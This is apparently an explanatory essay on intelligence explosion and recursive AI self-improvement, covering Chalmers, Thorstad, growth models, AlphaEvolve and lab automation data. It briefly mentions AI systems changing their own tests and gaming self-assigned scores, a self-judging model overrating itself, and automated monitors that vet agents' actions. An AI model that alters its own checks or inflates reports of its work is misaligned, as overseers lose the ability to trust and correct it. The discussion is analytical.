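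Whether one system pulls ahead depends largely on how easily improvements spread. When Yudkowsky wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by about 3 per cent, partly because China could import knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees never caught up with humans because genes for better brains didn't cross between the species. An AI would be more likely to pull ahead if its improvements didn't work in other systems, if few projects were close to it and they kept their methods secret, or if progress was so fast that a week's lead was decisive. Yudkowsky conceded that the success of open-source chess programs, which share their improvements, had moved him somewhat towards Hanson's view. Most leading language models now share a basic design, the transformer, which helps ideas to spread, but companies publish less about how they build them.

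An intelligence explosion could involve a single AI system or many. A thousand systems that trade their discoveries could go through an intelligence explosion together if the improvements made all of them better at improving AI.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument so that anyone who rejects it has to say where it goes wrong. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion, each of which holds only if no "defeater" intervenes:

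1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. AI+ will follow within decades of the first AI.
3. AI++ will follow within decades of the first AI+.
4. So AI++ too will arrive within centuries.

These time spans allow a much slower transition than Yudkowsky expects. Chalmers deliberately defines a defeater narrowly, as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. If a defeater could be anything that stops an explosion, the conclusion would be close to trivial.

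Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that such a simulation would count as AI. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers hold that a simulated brain might behave intelligently without understanding or experiencing anything. Chalmers avoids this objection by defining intelligence by behaviour, since a machine that behaves like a superintelligence will change the world whether or not it is conscious.

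The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Some methods are "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve them to produce more intelligent systems. Copying a brain may not be extendible, because a more exact copy wouldn't be more intelligent. Engineers can extend machine learning by improving the learning algorithm or training for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so this premise looks stronger than it did in 2010.

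The third premise contains Good's missing step, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. The thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer could then design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. The thesis only has to hold for one type of AI, over as many generations as it takes to reach AI++.

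The argument requires some ability, such as programming, for which having more of it makes a system proportionately better at creating systems that have it. It doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. Other abilities would then rise only if they were linked to that one. Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three groups. Structural obstacles would prevent intelligence from building on itself: humans might already be near the upper limit, be unable to create anything smarter than themselves, or find that returns diminish. Correlation obstacles would confine an explosion to abilities that nobody cares about. Manifestation obstacles, which he calls defeaters, include war, other disasters, and shortages of energy or money. People or machines might also choose not to build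 the next system for lack of motivation, or might stop others from building it. Chalmers considers these choices the most likely obstacles, and diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle.

### How quickly the gains shrink

A worked example shows why diminishing returns matter so much. Suppose the first system has a capability of 1 and its successor is 10 per cent better. In the first case in the table, every later generation is also 10 per cent better than the one before. In the middle case, each percentage gain is 99 per cent as large as the last. In the final case, each percentage gain is half the previous one, so 10 per cent is followed by 5 and then 2.5, the figures Chalmers uses for diminishing returns.

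| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is 99% of the last | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.49 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 45 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 460 | 1.21 |
| Limit | none | about 17,300 | about 1.21 |

Steady gains of 10 per cent per generation multiply capability a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain starts at 10 per cent and halves each generation, capability converges to about 1.21 times its starting level. The gains add up to only 20 per cent (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on), and compounding them can't raise capability above *e* to the power 0.2, or about 1.22 times its starting level, because 1 + *x* is never greater than *e* to the power *x*. Shorter generations only bring the system to the same limit sooner.

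The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised this objection against Chalmers, saying that a series of ever smaller gains will reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument stipulates a minimum gain per generation, so McDermott's series violates one of its premises. This reply is correct, but it leaves open whether the premise is true. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thinks the argument may depend largely on it.

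The middle column is a problem for sceptics too. Its gains also diminish and its total also converges, but the limit is about 17,300 times the starting level, and a hundredfold increase takes only 65 generations. If each gain were 95 per cent of the last, the limit would be about 7 times the starting level. So knowing that returns diminish settles very little without knowing how quickly they do.

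### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, through acceleration that continues until it reaches that level. This is a demanding version of the hypothesis, so an AI that became ten times as capable in a year and then stalled would be consistent with his thesis, even though the change would be noticeable.

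**Good ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the semiconductor industry kept increasing its research effort, and by the end each doubling took about 18 times as much effort as at the start. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same trend, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

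Yudkowsky would reply that all these figures come from researchers who never got any smarter or faster. The Moore's law case gives a rough idea of how much that could matter. Research effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, or about 7 per cent a year, while transistor counts doubled every two years, or about 41 per cent a year. If research effort had grown as fast as transistor counts, it would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the research. This doesn't prove that an explosion would happen, because more transistors don't produce proportionally more research, and research productivity in AI software may decline at a very different rate. But progress slows only if research productivity falls faster than research capacity grows.

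Bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If engineers can eliminate nine-tenths of a program's running time but cannot reduce the rest, the program becomes at most ten times as fast. Thorstad expects self-improvement to have similar bottlenecks. Search methods and neural networks may already be near their best possible performance, and better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can quickly make thousands of times more efficient.

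Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates an agent that makes progress by testing ideas and is limited by the time the tests take. A more intelligent agent chooses better ideas but can't make a test run faster. In the simulation, an agent that picks the best idea 90 per cent of the time can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10 per cent of the time. Even an agent that always picked the best idea needed 902 units of time when tests were slow and physical, compared with 9.4 when they were fast and digital.

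Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent system, unlike the uranium bricks in a nuclear pile, would look for ways around bottlenecks. It would choose improvements that need no new factories for as long as those lasted, and by then it might be clever enough to build factories differently. It is reasonable to expect this for some bottlenecks, but for others it is only a hope. Luuk's model excludes such workarounds by assumption, since no amount of intelligence can shorten a test or replace it with one that needs fewer resources. Luuk also accepts that purely digital work weakens the limit. Much AI research is digital, but training a large model takes time too, so the argument depends on which steps in that research are hard to speed up.

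**Intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs.** The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, yet few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If that holds generally, exponential growth in intelligence would need inputs that grow faster than exponentially.

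Part of the answer is that whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, on which each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers concedes that his argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of it. The solution is to measure how much faster a better system improves the next one, because the feedback loop depends on that. Scores in chess or weather forecasting provide little evidence about it.

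Thorstad argues that the growth assumption is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and he finds very little. Chalmers's main example is Alan Turing. In his account, Turing had only a modest advantage in design ability over an average person, but Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the very start of a field, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer. It also isn't clear that the gap in design ability was small.

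Thorstad is equally critical of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* models the growth of intelligence as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each further unit of intelligence requires. To derive runaway growth, Bostrom supposes that capability had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance was falling. But the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant. Thorstad argues that the history, corrected for this, suggests recalcitrance has been rising.

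Both criticisms seem right, and neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has shown that large gains will continue for many generations. Defenders can still reply that sceptics are also making a claim about how gains change over time, since an explosion is ruled out only if gains shrink quickly enough to stop it early. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had left human minds close to the maximum. A ceiling far above the human level also limits the force of Thorstad's separate point that physics and finite resources will eventually stop growth, because a very large explosion could happen first. In his 2022 working paper, Thorstad called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible". In the published version he calls them "undersupported", a more cautious claim that is easier to defend.

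### What needs measuring

Reasoning alone supports part of the case. If people build a machine that designs AI better than they do, they should expect it to be able to improve its own design, and there is no good reason to think that progress must stop at the human level. But Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is more than this reasoning shows. What happens after the first few improvements depends on quantities that his argument doesn't include.

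The main question is how each gain compares with the last. In the example above, the total improvement was sevenfold when each gain was 95 per cent of the one before and 17,000-fold when it was 99 per cent, and nobody can tell which figure is right by thinking about the nature of intelligence. The other questions are how long each generation takes, which steps in AI research resist automation, and how quickly one laboratory's improvements reach its rivals. Chalmers and Yudkowsky had to look for answers in Turing's career and the fossil record, because no AI system of their time did enough AI research to measure.

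## What recursive self-improvement of AI would involve

An AI system that improves today's AI works much as an AI company's engineers do. It changes part of the process that produces models, runs that process and checks whether the result is better. Popular accounts of self-improvement often describe a program that rewrites its own source code, but the program that runs a large language model is fairly short, and a better version makes the model faster or cheaper to run without making it much more capable. The capability comes from the weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody yet knows how to make a model much more intelligent by editing them directly.

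### The parts of AI development

The harness is the quickest part of an AI system to change. It is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and a memory. A model inside a harness can work through a long task step by step, and developers call the combination an agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that changing the harness is the most concrete way for an agent to rewrite itself, because the harness is ordinary text and code that the agent can open and edit.

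Some of what researchers call self-improvement does not change the AI system. A model that rereads its draft and corrects a mistake can produce a better answer within seconds, but it starts the next task no more capable than before.

For the slower parts, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates about three months to train a leading model, many months to put new chip technology to use, and years to build chip factories. The other times in the table are rough guides.

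| Part | What changes | How developers test the change | Time for one turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Instructions, tools, memory and the code that connects them | Run the agent on tasks with known answers | Minutes to days |
| Weights | The numbers inside the model, through further training | Compare scores before and after | Hours to weeks for an existing model, about three months for a new one |
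| Training data | The texts, problems and AI-written examples the model learns from | Train small models on the old and new data | Days to weeks, then a full training run |
| Training methods | The learning algorithm, the rewards and the code that runs them | Time the code, or train small models with each method | Minutes for a speed test, weeks for a test of quality, then a full training run |
| Architecture | The layout of the neural network | Train models of several sizes and see whether the advantage lasts | Weeks to months, then a full training run |
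| Chip design | The circuits that do the calculations | Simulate the design, then make sample chips | Many months to a few years |
| Chip production | The factories, their machines and their materials | Count the working chips that come out | Years, or decades for a new manufacturing technique |

Developers can't afford to train a full-size model to test every idea about data, methods or architecture. They try ideas on small models first, but an advantage that appears there may vanish at full size. So an AI that produced a thousand promising ideas a day would still have to wait for large training runs to find out which worked.

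Chips take longer to improve because the tests are physical. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on today's chips, took about thirty years to go from the first laboratory experiments to mass production.

Speed helps only if the test can tell a better version from a worse one. Chen and colleagues rank tests by reliability, from programs that check formal proofs at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. They find that self-improvement has worked best where the tests are most reliable. Models that train on their own solutions improve at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and do worse elsewhere. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. In a study of nine models translating literature, rounds of revision mostly made the text more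 fluent, with smaller and less consistent gains in accuracy. A model that trains on scores it gives itself can learn to get high scores without doing better work.

### One system step by step: AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It searches for better programs by a kind of artificial evolution, with Google's Gemini language models supplying the mutations:

1. An engineer provides a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores any version automatically.
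2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier versions from a database and puts them in a prompt along with their scores.
3. The Gemini models propose changes to the code. A fast model makes many suggestions, and a stronger one makes fewer but better ones.
4. The scoring program runs each new version and scores it.
5. Promising versions go into the database, and the process returns to step 2.

Google DeepMind used this method in a system called AlphaEvolve to improve a kernel that multiplies large tables of numbers during the training of Gemini. The kernel splits each multiplication into blocks, and the best split depends on the chip and the size of the tables. According to Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaEvolve, the system used Gemini models to find a rule for choosing the blocks that made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average, which cut the training time of later Gemini models by about 1 per cent.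 AlphaEvolve also reduced the time needed to optimise a kernel from months of engineers' work to days of automated experiments.

The two percentages differ because this kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only around 5 per cent. If every new model found another 1 per cent saving, it would take 69 models to halve the training time, or about seventeen years at three months per model. But AlphaEvolve can work on many programs at once, and according to the same paper, a better scheduling rule recovered on average 0.7 per cent of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. Many small savings could add up to a large one if the remaining programs have room for improvement and someone can write a reliable scoring program for each.

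People chose which kernel to improve and decided what counted as better. AlphaEvolve's own search procedure did not change during the project.

### Getting better at tasks and getting better at improving

A survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, expresses this distinction as an equation. They call the mechanism that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes the "Improver". In slightly simplified notation, one turn of the loop is

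*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ, Φₖ)

where *X*ₖ is the current version of whatever is changing, Φₖ is the feedback on it and *I*ₖ is the Improver. In the AlphaEvolve case, *X* was the kernel, Φ was its measured speed, and *I* was the combination of Gemini, the database and the search procedure. The kernel changed at every turn, while *I* stayed the same.

Improvement becomes recursive when *I* improves too. A system can improve *I* directly by editing its own search procedure or the way it learns from failures. *I* can also improve indirectly if cheaper training leads to a better Gemini and engineers put that model into AlphaEvolve, even if nobody changes the search procedure.

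Liu and colleagues warn that a series of better and better agents does not show that the Improver has improved. A fixed Improver can keep producing gains for some time. One test is to give the old and new Improvers the same starting model and computing budget, and see which produces the better successor. The automated researchers cited by Chen and colleagues might well fail this test. They did better from one project to the next without accumulating any knowledge of method, which Chen and colleagues call "scientific amnesia".

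In programming, the two kinds of progress are hard to separate. AI developers spend much of their time writing and repairing code, so a model trained to program for customers is also a better tool for AI research. A model that gets better at medical questions, by contrast, is not much more useful for building its successor. The overlap in programming may be one reason why AI companies have automated so much of their own work.

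Chen and colleagues use the term "bounded self-refinement" for cases where a system improves against a fixed outside test and people check the results. Nearly all the papers they surveyed describe this kind of improvement. In open-ended self-improvement, the system would also change its own tests. That would remove a limit, because a system can't get better at anything its tests don't measure. It would also remove the main safeguard, since scores could rise while the system got worse at what people wanted. But the survey covers only published work, and the companies with the most advanced systems don't publish everything they do.

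### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Forethought, divide AI development into three loops according to what AI would have to automate.

In the software loop, AI improves everything except the chips (the first five rows of the table). The main example is a company that automates all of its research and engineering. The time lag is mostly the three months needed to train a new leading model. Improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning (short further training), take much less time, so part of the loop can run between large training runs.

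In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. The same number of factories then produces better chips. Developers can use those chips to train more capable models or to run more AI researchers at once, and either would speed up the design of the next chips. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that they would need about a year to match the existing stock of chips. They base this on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which had been doubling every twelve months. Companies could shorten the delay by devoting a larger share of their new chips to training.

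In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them, so chips increase in number as well as quality. New factories take years to build.

Of the three loops, software would probably start first, followed by chip technology and then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can most easily automate their own work, since they can observe it and generate the training data themselves. Chip technology is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other companies, the tasks are more varied, and many experiments require physical equipment. Chip production also needs advanced robots, which have improved relatively slowly.

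Three kinds of intelligence explosion follow, depending on how many loops it takes:

| Kind | Loops it needs | Longest time lag | Who would probably hold the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software only | Months | The owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months | Also the chip supply chain, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
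| Full-stack | All three | Years | Countries with a strong industrial base as well, possibly including China and the Gulf states |

Showing that software progress will run out therefore rules out only the first kind of explosion, which relies on software alone. Better chips could still sustain an explosion, and would also make room for further software improvements. Adding a feedback loop does not slow the others down. Davidson and colleagues call the AI-technology kind, which adds better chips, less sudden because it would matter on its own only if the software loop had proved too weak.

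The time lags also aren't fixed. AI might find faster ways to build factories, and a company could train for half as long if its training became twice as efficient. Davidson and colleagues expect anyone in a hurry to use the fastest improvements first and move on to slower ones as those run out. Yudkowsky expected something similar of a self-improving AI.

They define the shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress by comparing how much progress speeds up with 1 per cent more AI researchers and with 1 per cent more human researchers. The shift begins when the AI effect is a tenth of the human effect and ends when it is nine-tenths. They think this could take from months to decades. The figures AI companies publish show how far the software loop has progressed, but don't measure the shift directly.

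### How much of the work AI does now

The most commonly cited figure is the share of code that AI writes. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This figure doesn't measure how difficult or valuable the code was, or how much time people spent deciding what to ask for and checking the results.

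Measures closer to the speed of research show smaller gains than the eightfold rise in merged code. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not yet believe its AI research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The figures cover different months and groups of people, but their order is what one would expect if faster coding leaves other steps as the bottleneck.

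Tom's Hardware objected that Anthropic had not shown how much of its models' recent progress came from this loop and how much from extra computing power, more data and human-led research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later offered a rough answer, after a small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to help from AI. Estimates of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

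Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a more direct measure, the share of AI research and development that AI performs. Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work while a person gave high-level instructions and supervised. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

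The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) explains how Anthropic got these numbers. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model rated the result on the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

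Claude was both the subject of the study and the judge, so any tendency to overrate its own contribution would raise the score. The rise since February may also look steeper than the underlying change. A task counts towards the 26 per cent only when Claude goes from collaborating to leading, so a modest improvement can add many tasks at once if they were already close to that threshold. Finally, a high rating means Claude does most of the work on a task, but it doesn't show how much sooner the task is finished or how much the task contributes to a better model.

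Supervision is partly automated too. 杨 reports in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at the same time in August. According to IT之家, one monitoring system checks the agents' actions before they take effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50.

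OpenAI has a "research intern" that handles tasks of a few days under human direction, and the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It cautions that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress will probably not keep pace with its figures for code and experiments.

In November, OpenAI published a second report, which measured where its agents still fall short. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. If agents can manage several days' work with human direction but fewer than half of these much shorter tasks alone, that direction is probably still contributing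 a lot. The researchers who use the agents most run up computing bills of as much as $23,000 a day.

### What people still do

AI is strongest where someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The 52-fold speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train real models 52 times as fast.

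Agents can also run a whole project once someone has chosen the problem. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how far they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in around a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, the usual risk with small-scale tests.

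Anthropic has weaker evidence about judgement. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 in 51 per cent of cases and those of Mythos Preview in 64 per cent. But Anthropic had chosen these moments because the researcher had done badly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The models' judgement is improving, but the test doesn't show that it is better than a good researcher's.

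At both companies, people still choose the problems, decide which results to trust, and abandon approaches that aren't working. They also decide whether to train a larger model and whether to release it.

Critics of Anthropic's argument can say that this remaining work matters most. Favaro and Clark reply that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. They also expect that models may eventually acquire research judgement, as they have other skills they once lacked. The first reply is persuasive for the near future, since much of the routine work is already automated. The second is harder to assess. Chen and colleagues divide the choice of research direction into checking whether a result holds up, which better tests could help to automate, and deciding what is worth testing,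 which their ranking of tests doesn't help with. Models have learned to write code from millions of quick, clear results showing whether a program works, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good one, and the answer may never be clear.

Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In the first, progress levels off, either because good judgement can't be trained by adding data and computing power or because chips and electricity run short. They consider this unlikely because progress hasn't yet slowed on any capability they can measure. In the second, AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge the results, and a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or more. They think the evidence points to this second future, although they note that new bottlenecks appear as old ones disappear. Anthropic's staff, for example, already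 have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue.

In the third, AI systems design and build their own successors. People would mostly check the work, and the pace would depend on how much computing power was available and how quickly the systems found more efficient ways to use it. Even then, Favaro and Clark expect much of the outside world to change more slowly. For example, learning a drug's effects over decades of use would still take decades, however intelligent the systems were.

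## Whether self-improvement could head for infinity

If AI systems designed their own successors, the pace of progress would depend on how much each improvement sped up the next. Economists and computer scientists study this with equations, some of which reach infinity at a definite date. Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford University, isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to follow such an equation to the end. But the equation can fit a process well until it gets close to that date, so it still matters which assumptions lead to infinity.

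### The power-law model

The usual starting point is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

where *A* is the capability of an AI system on some scale, d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it rises, and *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* is the elasticity that separated the kinds of growth earlier: if capability rises by 1 per cent, improvement becomes about *r* per cent faster. The model assumes that *r* is the same at every level of capability.

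To solve the equation, divide both sides by *A*ʳ and add up the small changes over time. If capability starts at 1, the result for any *r* other than 1 is

*A*¹⁻ʳ = 1 + (1 − *r*)*kt*

When *r* is 0.5, the left side is the square root of *A*. It rises in a straight line, so *A* grows roughly with the square of time, which is slower than any exponential. When *r* is 1, this formula doesn't apply, and *A* grows exponentially, with *A* = *e*ᵏᵗ.

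When *r* is above 1, the left side is 1 divided by a positive power of *A*, while the right side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at *t* = 1/((*r* − 1)*k*). The left side can reach zero only if *A* becomes infinite, so *A* reaches infinity at that time.

The table shows what this means if capability starts out growing at 10 per cent a year (*k* = 0.1).

| *r* | First doubling | Each later doubling | Infinite after |
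|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 1.41 times as long as the last | never |
| 1 | 6.9 years | as long as the last | never |
| 1.1 | 6.7 years | 0.93 times as long as the last | 100 years |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 0.71 times as long as the last | 20 years |
| 2 | 5.0 years | half as long as the last | 10 years |

In the bottom row, the doublings take 5 years, 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, so infinitely many fit into a decade. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce an infinity. He then found that an exponent closer to 1 delays the infinity, but any exponent above 1 still produces one.

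Diminishing returns don't necessarily keep *r* below 1. In a standard economic model of research, progress is proportional to *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β), where *L* is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is larger the faster new ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − β, and growth is slower than exponential. But if AI does the research, more efficient AI also means more researchers on the same chips. *L* then rises in proportion to *A*, and the exponent on *A* becomes 1 + λ − β. This is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, even though both kinds of diminishing returns are still at work. (Estimates of *r* come in the next section.)

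Ord points out that *A* measures efficiency in this version, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of research labour without any researcher becoming more intelligent. He treats the model as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on increasing their intelligence.

### Growth that is super-exponential but never infinite

Economists use a power law because it is convenient, and there is no guarantee that AI research follows one. A more general equation is d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), where *f* can be any rule that turns a level of capability into a speed of improvement. To climb a small step d*A* at speed *f*(*A*) takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*). The time needed to climb all the way from the starting level *A*₀ is therefore

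*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to infinity

Capability becomes infinite at time *t*\* if this integral is finite, and otherwise stays finite at every date. For capability to become infinite, the speed *f*(*A*) must also stay above zero, because growth stops at any level where it falls to zero. This is an old test, known as Osgood's test, which Ichida (2026) states as a theorem in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*. For a power law, it gives the same answer as before, since the integral of 1/*A*ʳ is finite only when *r* is above 1.

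The test also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, a case that power laws leave out. If *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, the percentage growth rate is log *A*, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(*A* log *A*) is log(log *A*), which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly, so capability never reaches infinity in a finite time. The solution is a double exponential, in which the logarithm of capability grows exponentially. Capability squares at equal intervals, so it might go from 10 to 100, 10,000, 100 million and then 10¹⁶. Kurzweil preferred this type of growth.

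Only a narrow range of equations behaves like this. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm makes growth head for infinity again, and any fixed power of *A* above 1 does the same. Ord gives one way *A* log *A* could arise. If *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each one's output is proportional to the logarithm of *A* because researchers learn a little from one another, then total output is proportional to *A* log *A*. He grants that duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth out of this narrow range. So if improvement were continuous, super-exponential growth would usually head for infinity.

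### Improvement comes in separate turns

Improvement happens in steps, because a laboratory has to finish a new model, chip or piece of software before using it. The equations so far assume instead that every gain, however small, immediately speeds up the search for the next one. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres away also grows in steps, with the volume jumping about every tenth of a second, when the sound arrives back at the microphone.

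Suppose *f*(*A*) = *A*², with *A* starting at 1 and *k* = 1 a year. Under the continuous equation, capability is infinite after one year. If the gain instead arrives only once a year, each year's capability is last year's plus its square, which gives 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442 and so on. Growth is still super-exponential, but after one year capability has only doubled. It stays finite at every later date, whatever *f* is, because a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity.

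Infinity in finite time therefore requires infinitely many turns in a finite time. Ord's main result, published in August 2026, gives the exact requirement. If *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on are the generation times of successive turns, capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two things are true:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains in capability add up to an infinite total.

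If the first condition fails, only finitely many turns happen before any given date. If the second fails, capability stays below some fixed level however many turns there are. If both hold, infinitely many turns are complete by a certain date, and capability has passed every finite level by then. Ord calls the first condition the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradoxes about dividing a finite stretch into infinitely many parts.

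Self-improvement can add up to an infinite gain even if each generation gains less than the last. Constant gains are enough, and so are gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, because their sum is infinite. But if generation times shrink in that same pattern, their sum is also infinite, so the process never reaches infinity in a finite time. That requires both an infinite total gain and a finite total time, and meeting one condition easily doesn't make up for failing the other.

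Two of Ord's examples show that this classification has little to do with practical speed. In the first, the *n*th turn takes 1/*n* years and multiplies capability, *A*, by 2 to the power *A*. If *A* starts at 1, it goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and then, after just over two years, to a number with 620 digits, but it never reaches infinity in finite time. In the second, the *n*th turn takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to capability. This system reaches infinity after about 100 years, but its first million turns take more than 13 years and raise capability by only about 14. The first system is therefore a far greater concern for anyone worried about a dangerously fast rise.

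A fixed minimum generation time rules out infinity. If every generation takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year, whatever happens in each. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Harness edits can be repeated very quickly, but they affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at AI research. An agent that keeps redesigning its own harness without changing the model inside it would probably soon run out of useful changes.

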